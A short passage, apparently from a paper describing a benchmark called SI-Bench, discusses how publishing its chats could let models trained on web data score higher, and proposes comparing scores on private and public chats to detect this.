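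A public release can also weaken the test, because developers collect training data from the web. A model that has trained on the SI-Bench chats may score higher on them than on new chats. This would matter less than in a multiple-choice test, since annotators score each reply afresh and there is no answer key to memorise. But a model could still learn what kind of reply scores 10, especially if it had seen high-scoring examples. Researchers could check for this by keeping some chats private and comparing scores on the private and public chats.
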